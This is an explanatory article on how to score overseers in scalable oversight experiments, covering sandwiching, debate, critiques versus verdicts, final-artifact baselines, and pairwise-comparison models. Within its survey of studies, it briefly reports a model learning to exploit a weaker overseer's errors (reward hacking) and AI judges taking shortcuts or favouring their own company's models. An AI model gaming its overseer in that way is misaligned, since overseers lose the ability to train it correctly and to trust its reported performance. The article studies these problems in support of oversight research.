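# How to score overseers when AI outputs are only partly correct

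## Why a known right answer makes overseers easy to score

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than the people who supervise them. Supervising means producing labels, ratings or criticisms good enough to train a system on, or to decide whether to use its work. Researchers have proposed many procedures for this, called oversight protocols. A person might review an AI's output alone, with a second AI that points out flaws, or after two AIs have argued opposite sides of the question (debate). The overseer is whoever reaches the verdict, which can be a person, a weaker AI model, or a person working with one.

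An oversight experiment tests how good the overseer's verdicts are, so the experimenter needs something trustworthy to compare them with. Most experiments so far have used an answer key. The overseer picks one of a few options for each question, and the score is the percentage of picks that match the key. This works very well for exam questions, but reports, code, plans and medical advice have no answer key and are usually right in some parts and wrong in others.

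### Sandwiching

The standard design, called "sandwiching", comes from a blog post by Ajeya Cotra, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra suggested choosing a model whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, whose judgement then serves as the standard. Cotra's examples included people who cannot code supervising a coding model, and people who know little economics or physics supervising long written answers. These were all "fuzzy" tasks, Cotra's word for tasks with no simple automatic signal of success.

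Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the idea at the AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their full design, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts come in only at the end, to check whether the non-experts were right. For a first experiment, the researchers relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using the labels of existing test sets in place of experts.

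Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants got only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find things. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and a separate 100 without it. The researchers then dropped one person from each task because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms unaided participants. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. They also tested it alone with a bare question, with five solved examples (MMLU only), and with the best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning.

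| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | – |
| Model, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

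The weighted vote pools the four remaining participants' answers and gives confident answers more weight. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, but worse than the experts. These results call for caution because participants saw the right answer after every question, which no real overseer would, and because dropping the two strongest people makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. Bowman and colleagues also list their use of only "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as a limit. The experiment left out Cotra's fuzzy tasks as well as the experts.

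### What fixed options give the experimenter

In exchange, the experiment became very easy to score. Each question has one label, so nobody has to read the participants' reasoning or decide how good an answer is. There is no grader (an expert or model that supplies the standard) whose fatigue, strictness or mistakes could affect the scores. The experimenter also knows that guessing would score 25% on average with four options and 50% with two.

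The uncertainty is simple as well. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of a right-or-wrong score, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For the assisted vote on MMLU, 78% of 100 questions, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points and the interval runs from about 70% to 86%. For the unassisted vote of 66% the standard error is 4.7 points. The two conditions used different questions, so the errors combine as $\sqrt{4.1^2+4.7^2}\approx 6.3$, and the 12-point gain has an interval from just below zero to 24 points. On QuALITY the same sum gives a gain of 36 points with an interval of 24 to 48. So the second result is solid and the first is borderline, at least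 for the votes, and a reader can work this out from four printed percentages without seeing a single verdict.

The formula works only when each answer is scored as simply right or wrong. Miller notes that the technical report on the Llama 3 models applied it to fractional scores, where it tends to overstate the standard error. The formula also assumes that questions are independent, so four people answering the same 100 questions can't be counted as 400 questions. In one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

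Even with a perfect answer key, plain accuracy can be misleading. If 80% of the AI's answers are right, an overseer who accepts everything scores 80%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore reports macro-F1. F1 for wrong answers combines the share of the overseer's rejections that were correct with the share of wrong answers the overseer caught. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for right answers, so both classes count equally however rare one is. Calculating it still takes only four counts: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected.

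Answer keys also contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The developers' own audit of 15 sets of test questions removed 5.3% of the items, most often because the key gave a wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces some such errors to ambiguous items that have no single defensible answer. These errors are a fairly mild problem for comparing overseers, because every overseer is scored against the same key. Unless one overseer shares the key's mistakes more than another does, the errors mostly shrink the differences between their scores.

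### An output that is partly correct

Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. The AI uses a sound method, comparing clinics that sent reminders with similar clinics that did not, before and after the reminders began. But one table gives a missed-appointment rate of 14% where the data show 17%, and the report concludes that reminders "will" cut missed appointments nationwide, which a comparison of a few clinics in one city cannot support.

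Three overseers read the report. One accepts it but says the conclusion goes too far. Another rejects it because of the wrong figure and never mentions the conclusion. The third gives it 3 out of 5, the same grade an expert gave, but criticizes the method for a flaw it does not have.

The first overseer found the worse error but let the report through anyway, which could be fine if somebody rewrites the last paragraph and quite bad if the hospital acts on it as it stands. The second found a real error but may have missed the worse one. The third gave the right grade for a bad reason. An experimenter who wants one number first has to decide whether to score the grade, the list of problems, or the report that finally reaches the hospital.

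Real outputs can be partly correct too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering and produced a few findings that interested the reviewers, but their main conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Both AI-written papers were clear rejections. One got 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 for quality and 1 for clarity, with 2 out of 6 overall.

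The agents could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which can be treated as the overseer. Its verdicts agreed with the experts', since it never recommended acceptance. Its critiques (written lists of problems) raised many of the same points, but they mixed the objections that the experts considered most damaging with numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Scored on accept or reject, the AI reviewer got both papers right, but so would an overseer that rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell from two bad papers which kind of reviewer they had.

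### What replaces the key, and what it costs

Without a key, the standard has to come from an expert reference, and experiments use four main kinds.

- Grades put each output on a scale, such as the 1-to-6 overall rating that Kirgis and colleagues collected.
- A rubric lists criteria that an output meets or fails. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had non-experts, mostly simulated by a model, guide an AI in writing software requirements, and scored each document by the share of intended requirements it satisfied. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, their protocol raised that share from 0.359 to 0.554 compared with ordinary conversation.
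- A defect list records an output's known flaws, so that the experimenter can see which ones an overseer finds. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes putting flaws in on purpose, and warns that it is hard to make them look natural.
- Comparisons record only which of two outputs is better. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), three outside experts judged 72 pairs of machine-written literature surveys this way.

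All four bring in noise, because experts disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level social scientists used a common rubric to judge 280 runs of AI-assisted research, without knowing which system had produced which. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but still far from the reliability of an answer key. Peer review is worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. When an overseer disagrees with a reference based on judgments like these, the overseer may be wrong, or the result may be due to which graders happened to be chosen.

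The other new problem is that the study's designers have to judge what counts as a good result, and adding more graders will not average that judgement out. The experts in *Deep Academic Survey* assessed organisation, writing and support from the literature, but nobody asked them to verify every technical claim, so a well-organised survey with some false statements could win its comparison. In the social-science study, a run failed if it ended in an approved paper with a critical defect, but succeeded if the human in charge spotted the flaw and refused to publish. That is a reasonable choice for studying whether oversight stops bad research, but a team measuring how much usable research came out would have scored the same runs differently.

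### Tasks of concern without an answer key

These difficulties help explain why experimenters keep using questions with known answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with other protocols by the accuracy of the overseer, whom debate researchers usually call the judge. Most recent work also measures accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people one true and one false statement about a scientific or technological development. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, where guessing would give 50%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also used questions with one correct answer. They report 62.1% accuracy for a protocol in which two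 AIs try to settle their disagreement, against 49.2% for debate. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles "because correctness is most directly measurable", and leave open whether their findings carry over to tasks where correctness is harder to measure.

Known correct answers let researchers check an overseer's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI overseer. The model learned to exploit the overseer's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its mathematics got worse. With debate, this took much longer to happen. The researchers could detect the exploitation only because they had the correct answers and kept them out of training. But they point out that where such answers exist, one would train on them directly and skip the overseer. The tasks that need oversight lack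 such answers, as with open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. Even in mathematics, their overseer judged only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning and a correct result counted as right.

This perhaps matters most for AI-produced alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Leike proposed building an automated alignment researcher and then asked what good alignment research is, a question for which there are often no labels. Parts of such work are easy to score. Anthropic reports, in a summary of *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, that its model Claude found training fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure. However, no benchmark shows whether a better score means a safer model.

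In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise; for example, anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors of judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of these. Researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They study stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and somebody has to judge how well the results apply to the real system. Somebody also has to combine the results, taking into account that ten reassuring papers resting on the same unproven assumption are worth much less than ten independent ones.

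On this view, even an AI with no harmful intent could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the remaining errors, but here they might be discovered only after someone had deployed the system.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, testing protocols on tasks that an expert finds easy to judge and a non-expert finds hard, with the expert's evaluation treated as the truth. This restores the experts to Cotra's sandwiching setup and lets experimenters use work that is partly right. It cannot test the worst cases, where the experts' own judgement fails, and success on the testable tasks would be only indirect evidence about those cases.

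### Ten invented outputs

Suppose a panel of experts has graded ten AI-written reports from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and two overseers have graded the same reports without seeing the panel's grades. All the numbers are made up.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Overseer A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
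| Overseer B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Overseer A grades each report one point higher than the experts do, up to the maximum of 5, and so gives all four of the best reports a 5. Overseer B gives the six weaker reports the same grades as the experts but swaps the 4s and 5s among the top four. Later sections compute different scores from this table, and which overseer comes out better depends on the score used.

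## Choosing what to score: the verdict, the critique or the finished work

The overseers in the ten-output example produce only grades, but real overseers usually produce more. Someone reviewing the hospital report might also correct it before it goes out. An experimenter can score the final artifact, which is the report as the overseer leaves it, instead of the verdict or the critique. The choice matters because the same person can do well on one and badly on another.

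### Two overseers and one bad report

Suppose the AI's report contains six errors and a panel of experts thinks the hospital should not use it. Ruth rejects the report and names one of the errors. She has no time to write a replacement, so the hospital gets nothing. Omar thinks the report is basically sound. He rewrites some passages, fixing three of the errors, which his notes describe as minor slips, and then approves it.

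| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict agrees with the experts | yes | no |
| Real errors named | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Errors that reach the hospital | 0 | 3 |
| Report delivered | no | yes |

Ruth has the better verdict and Omar the better critique. Which of them has the better final artifact depends on what the hospital would do without a report. If it can wait, no report is probably better than one with three errors. If it has to decide this week and would otherwise use the uncorrected draft, it is better off with Omar's version.

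### What a verdict can hide

Scoring verdicts isolates judgement. Every overseer judges the same outputs and does nothing else, so the score doesn't depend on skill at writing or repair, or on luck in which draft the overseer gets. However, an overseer can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, or for no reason.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often AI models reviewing code for computer chips reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of modules, one buggy and one correct, without running them. AI graders then checked the explanation behind every correct "buggy" verdict. Across all models, 94% of these explanations cited the real defect, so for good reviewers the verdict was a fair guide to the reasoning. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules,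 which suggests that many of its catches came from a tendency to reject modules in general. In another case, two models rejected a module with a faulty reset but cited legal syntax as the reason.

Giving an overseer less evidence can create the same gap. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice when an answer relies on a superseded technical document. In a pilot, a Gemini model that saw only the citation objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for just 11.

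An overseer can also get the right answer by relying on agreement between the participants. Elasky and colleagues found that one of their AI judges, gpt-oss, checked answers for itself when it had no such agreement to rely on. When it could read opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it took shortcuts, even on questions it got right. An accuracy score gives those answers full credit, though the same shortcut would presumably fail when both participants are wrong.

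### What a critique adds

Asking overseers for their reasons helps to show whether they are more perceptive or just stricter. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude models review 90 code changes at different effort settings. Of these changes, 55 were wrong, mostly in ways that the usual tests missed. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Most rejections of wrong changes named the defect that a stricter test had exposed, and higher effort added rejections of this kind, which suggests that the model had not merely become stricter. AI models classified the reasons and no person validated the classifications, so this finding is less secure than the results on verdicts.

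Critiques take more work to score because somebody has to decide whether the stated reason matches the real one. For comparisons in which one answer contained a planted error, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) credited an explanation only if it identified that error. Saying that the other answer was better in general, or complaining about something else, earned no credit. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives no credit to an overseer who finds a genuine error that nobody planted.

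The graders can also be biased. In Mahmud's audit, the two main AI graders agreed on 93% of explanations, yet each favored models from its own company by up to 9 percentage points.

Reasons and evidence can also get separate scores. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could identify an important decision by a coding agent and, separately, whether they could locate the evidence for it. Scoring the evidence separately is useful if a person will check the monitor's claims, since a correct warning that doesn't point to the evidence leaves that person with most of the checking to do.

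A critique score is a poor substitute for a verdict score. It can underrate an overseer who senses that something is wrong but can't explain it, and it can overrate someone like Omar, who found three errors but misjudged how much they mattered.

### When better critiques do not produce better verdicts

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) mainly reports experiments on CriticGPT, a model trained to point out problems in code, which caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. An appendix describes a direct test of whether such critiques help people make better decisions.

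The researchers took hard problems like those in programming contests, where a suite of tests establishes whether a program works. They sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one program passed and the other failed. Contractors saw both programs, with an AI critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running the code. The critiques made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

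McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for the task. Finding programs that people struggled to tell apart took many samples, whereas the critic got one attempt at each program and could not spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version, without the search procedure the team later used to make critiques more thorough. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the experiment about the value of good critiques, because the contractors didn't have any. The experiment does show that success at finding bugs in one set of programs may not carry over to a set with harder bugs.

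The paired format may have made things worse. The main evaluations used programs with known bugs, so there was always a real bug to find. In each pair, one program was correct, so any serious complaint about it pointed the contractor towards the wrong choice. Someone who receives objections to both programs and can't run either has to work out which objections are true, which may be nearly as hard as finding the bug unaided.

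Judging and explaining also diverged among the AI models. The researchers trained classifiers only to predict whether someone had inserted a bug, then looked at the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critic models still caught the bug in about 54% of them. A low verdict score for one model is therefore weak evidence that a related model would miss the problem when asked to write a critique.

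Later studies with people have measured both judgements and reasons, with mixed results. The largest, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI system privately sent peer reviewers suggestions on nearly 19,000 reports, mostly asking them to make vague criticisms more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reports. Two researchers compared 100 revised reports with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the comparison doesn't cover the many who ignored them.

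Verdicts were similar with and without the feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers in the group with feedback and 30.8% in the group without, a difference that chance could explain, and the change in reviewers' average scores did not differ significantly between the groups. This does not necessarily mean the feedback failed. The AI system was built to clarify points that reviewers had already made, so there was little reason to expect different decisions. The trial also cannot show whether the decisions should have changed, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

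*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had people read AI reasoning that sometimes contained errors. Participants' trust in and agreement with the reasoning depended more on whether they endorsed the final verdict than on whether they had detected an error. When the verdict was wrong by the benchmark's labels, they also reported more errors in error-free reasoning. So a person's critique isn't an independent check on their verdict if they reach the verdict first and then look for faults to support it. Where the task allows, experimenters can reduce this problem by asking for faults before revealing the AI's conclusion.

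### The final artifact needs baselines

A correct critique improves the work only if someone acts on it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that software projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, against 56.5% of those made by people. Code also grew more in length and complexity when projects adopted AI suggestions than when they adopted human ones. Adoption is a poor measure of whether a suggestion was right, since developers may trust people more. But an experimenter who cares about the code that people eventually run has a reason to score that code.

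The difficulty is that three things determine the quality of the final artifact: how good the AI's draft was, how well the overseer judged it, and how well the overseer could repair it. Baselines help to pull these apart. If a higher $Q$ means better work, the two most useful comparisons are

$$\text{gain over the AI}=Q_{\text{together}}-Q_{\text{AI draft}}$$

$$\text{gain over the human}=Q_{\text{together}}-Q_{\text{human alone}}$$

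In Omar's case, a report's quality score can be minus the number of errors in it. The AI's draft scores −6 and his corrected version −3, so he improved on the AI by 3. If he would have made five errors writing the report without the AI in the same amount of time, then working with the AI improved his score by 2, and the two together did better than either alone. If he would have made only two errors by himself, he still improved the draft by 3, but the hospital would have had a better report without the AI.

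The draft baseline also keeps an overseer from getting credit for a better AI. If next year's model produces a report with two errors and Omar passes it on unchanged, his final artifact will improve from three errors to two, even though he contributed nothing.

The people who provide the human-alone baseline should not see the AI's work first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text, some of them with AI suggestions. Those with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels shifted towards the AI's. AI models appeared much more accurate when scored against these labels than against labels from people working alone. An expert reference made by correcting AI drafts would be skewed towards the AI's answers in the same way.

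A new oversight protocol should also be compared with people consulting the AI in the ordinary way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more structured kinds of assistance had no overall advantage over ordinary consultation. If the researchers had compared them only with people working alone, they could have mistaken the benefit of having an AI for the benefit of the protocol.

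Baselines still don't separate an overseer's judgement from their skill at repair. One way to separate them is to give every overseer's critique to the same editor, who fixes only the listed problems. Differences between the edited reports then come from what the overseers found and how clearly they described it.

### When refusing to publish counts as success

How a missing artifact is treated can change the result of a whole experiment. The social-science study, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, is an example. Its main experiment used 200 of the 280 runs, 25 for each combination of two workflows and four datasets. In one workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried each project from research question to draft paper with no human check. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect,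 and publication. The reviewers passed or failed each run on three criteria, and the majority decided.

| Percentage of runs | Human approval and fixed code | AI unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 83 | 37 |
| Causal method credible | 65 | 31 |
| Results and text consistent | 78 | 29 |
| Counted as a failure | 16 | 72 |

The bottom row looks odd because 35 of the 100 runs with human approval lacked a credible causal method, yet only 16 counted as failures. This is because a justified refusal to publish counts as a success. In one such case, the AI tried to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. The two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, and early drafts played this down. The person refused to approve the paper.

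That was surely the right decision, but it left no usable paper, and counting good papers gives a much less clear result. Without human checks, 28 runs in 100 had no failures. With human approval, at most 65 in 100 can have passed all three criteria, and as few as 26 could have passed if no run failed more than one. Failures probably overlapped a good deal, so the true number is likely well above 26. Still, the published percentages don't rule out that oversight stopped a lot of bad research without producing more good research. The researchers do not report how many papers people refused, a number that would help settle the question.

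The scoring rule also favours caution. Someone who refused every paper would have had a failure rate of zero, while the unchecked AI had no way to refuse anything. The study did not test whether different people would have made the same decisions.

The fall from 72% to 16% also combines the effect of human approval with that of the fixed code. A further 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the two effects, with 20 runs in each condition. Where fixed code did the analysis, 4 runs failed with human approval and 7 failed without it. Where the AI wrote its own code, 9 failed with approval and 14 without. Human approval probably helped, but a difference of three or five runs out of 20 is much smaller than the headline fall, and each could easily be chance. The study had no condition in which researchers worked without AI, so it can't show whether they did better with it.

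### When finished work is complete but wrong

A final artifact can also get a good grade for the wrong quality. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by grading completeness and validity separately. In the study, 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI coding agent that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record. Completeness meant having the four required parts in the notebook, such as working code and example results. Validity meant dealing sensibly with the missing record and avoiding basic mistakes in building and testing the model.

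When the researchers asked the agent to do the whole task in one go, it built the substitute from the same variables that it then used to make predictions. The model was in effect predicting its own inputs, so its reported accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. This fault, called label leakage, appeared in 11 of the 15 participants' notebooks that contained a trained model, and none of those 11 participants noticed it.

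Novices' notebooks were about 15% more complete than experts', but experts scored higher on validity (59% against 50%). With 20 participants, both gaps are uncertain. The clearer pattern was that people who stayed more involved, leaving less to the AI, finished less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understood their work better (+0.73). Two designers submitted complete notebooks but could not answer any of the questions about what they had made. A single grade for overall quality might well have ranked them near the top.

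The draft the agent produced in one go serves as a rough baseline. When left alone, the agent tended to produce leakage. Four notebooks had none, but only two participants showed any awareness of the problem when asked, so at least two of the four came from people who gave no sign of understanding the danger. A score based on the finished notebook would still credit those people with successful oversight.

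Ma and colleagues excluded three notebooks from the validity analysis because their completeness score was zero, which left nothing to grade. That is sensible for measuring the quality of finished work, but the validity scores then describe only people who produced something, so such an analysis would leave Ruth out.

To measure judgement more directly, the researchers gave everyone the same flawed plan and notebook to review without AI. In the notebook, 70% of participants noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use the tool under study. Nobody noticed that the text described a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. Because everyone reviewed the same material, a more helpful draft or more skilful use of the agent could not explain differences in what they found.

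### Choosing by purpose

The experimenter should score whatever somebody will use afterwards. If the verdicts will decide what an AI learns from or which outputs are released, the experimenter should score the verdicts on a fixed set of outputs that every overseer sees. Better verdicts do not guarantee better training, so the effect on training needs a separate test. If another person will act on the overseer's list of problems, the experimenter should score the critique. The critique is also worth checking when the overseer will face unfamiliar outputs, because an overseer who reached the right verdicts by luck is unlikely to keep doing so.

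To find out whether people should do a job with an AI, experimenters should score the finished work and compare it with both the AI's draft and the work of people without the AI. They should decide before the experiment how much a refusal is worth, and report refusals separately so that readers who value them differently can recalculate the scores. A hospital that wants someone to keep bad reports out should hire Ruth, while one that wants an editor should prefer Omar, unless he would do better writing the report himself.

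## Collecting expert ratings, comparisons or both

Experts have to judge how good the work is before the experimenter can score either Ruth's verdict or Omar's corrected report. They can grade one output at a time (rating) or read two outputs and choose the better one (comparison).

Ratings put work from different tasks on one scale. If a panel gives a hospital report a 4 and a staffing plan a 2, it has rated the report as better work without comparing the two directly. But ratings also depend on how each expert uses the scale. If one expert gives three reports 2, 3 and 4 and a stricter one gives them 1, 2 and 3, they disagree on every rating even though they would make the same choices if they compared the reports. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either report is any good, since the better one might be excellent or only less dangerous than the other.

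### From choices to a scale

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output $i$ a quality $q_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(q_i-q_j))}$$

Fitting the model means finding the qualities that make the experts' choices most likely. Suppose experts prefer report X to Y in 73 of 100 choices, and Y to Z in 73 of 100. Each gap in quality is then $\ln(73/27)\approx 1$, so we can put Z at 0, Y at 1 and X at 2. The model predicts that X beats Z with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$. One scale describes the experts' choices well if they choose X over Z about 88 times in 100, but not if they do so only 55 times. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so qualities of 100, 101 and 102 would fit equally well, and the model can't show whether the three reports are all excellent or all terrible.

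Elo ratings, which come from chess, place outputs on a similar scale by updating their ratings after each comparison. Every output starts at the same rating, say 1500. Each comparison changes an output's rating by $K(o-E)$, where $o$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and $K$ sets the step size. With $K=32$ and two equally rated outputs, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An output that beats a much lower-rated one gains almost no points.

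Elo counts a tie as half a win. Davidson's extension of Bradley–Terry gives ties their own probability, which is $\nu/(2+\nu)$ for two equally good outputs and falls as the difference in their quality grows. The parameter $\nu$ measures how readily the experts call a tie and is estimated from the data. A tie can mean that both outputs are good or that both are bad, so it helps to offer these as separate options. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used such labels on 100 pairs of reasoning paths, and all three chose the same label for 70 of the pairs.

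Sometimes no single scale fits the comparisons. An expert may make intransitive choices, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This can be carelessness, but a panel can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose three experts, who care most about accuracy, completeness and clarity respectively, rank the reports X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Bradley–Terry gives all three reports the same quality, which hides a real disagreement.

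AI judges produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's choices generally became more intransitive as the systems it compared got closer in quality, possibly because it was guessing. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes cycles in the choices an open model from OpenAI made about whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas. Sampling noise didn't explain those cycles, and neither did the wording and order of the prompts. Repeating the question won't remove a cycle of that kind, but asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity might.

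The other practical problem is the number of pairs, which is $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ outputs, or 45 for ten outputs and 1,225 for fifty. Experts needn't judge them all, because comparing X with Y and Y with Z also gives some evidence about X and Z, but errors carry through long chains of indirect comparisons. With long outputs, experts spend most of the time reading. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked AI-written research reports three at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. At that pace, an expert could rate ten reports in about two and a half hours, but would need over 22 hours to read them afresh for all 45 pairs. Ranking three at a time is a sensible way to reduce the reading, since each set yields three comparisons.

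### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

The cleanest test of the two methods is Zhao, Lin and colleagues' (2026) *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, in which the same experts rated and compared the same Chinese paintings. Each of the three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure) had 50 paintings and its own five specialists, who judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

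The experts first graded every painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate the grades. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, choosing a winner or a tie on each quality. This produced 3,750 grades and 45,900 comparisons.

The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings, using Elo for the comparisons. They then measured agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

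| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $W$ among the five experts | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Rank correlation between two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Sets of one good, one medium and one poor painting in the right order | 92% | 86% |
| Pairs on which all five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total expert hours | 108 | 7 |

The first three rows are averages or results from the induced rankings. For the fourth, the researchers converted grades into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs. Comparisons had a higher $W$ than grades in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality because experts used the grading scale differently. One expert's average grade was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Cycles were rare, making up 0.1% to 4.5% of each expert's triples.

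Some of the advantage of comparisons could come from the study's design. Each expert graded each painting once per quality but judged it in about 24 comparisons, so mistakes in the comparisons could average out. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. They couldn't rule out that experts compared more consistently because they had already seen every painting in the rating phase.

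The bottom row is perhaps the most useful for an experimenter on a budget. Comparing took about 15 times as long as rating. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours on average and gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with that of the full comparison panel. Three experts' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and reached 0.910 with the full rating panel. Because the two correlations use different panels, this comparison is rough, but it suggests hiring more raters before paying for thousands of comparisons.

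### Anchoring the order to grades

Zhao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of judgement, taking the order from the comparisons and the level from a few ratings. For each category and quality they looked for two paintings at each of the grades 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts disagreed least. These are the anchors. The program runs Elo on the comparisons, and after each pass it moves every anchor 15% of the way back towards a target set by its grade. A curve through the anchors then converts each Elo rating $q$ into a grade $s$:

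$$s=1+\frac{4}{1+\exp(-(aq+b))}$$

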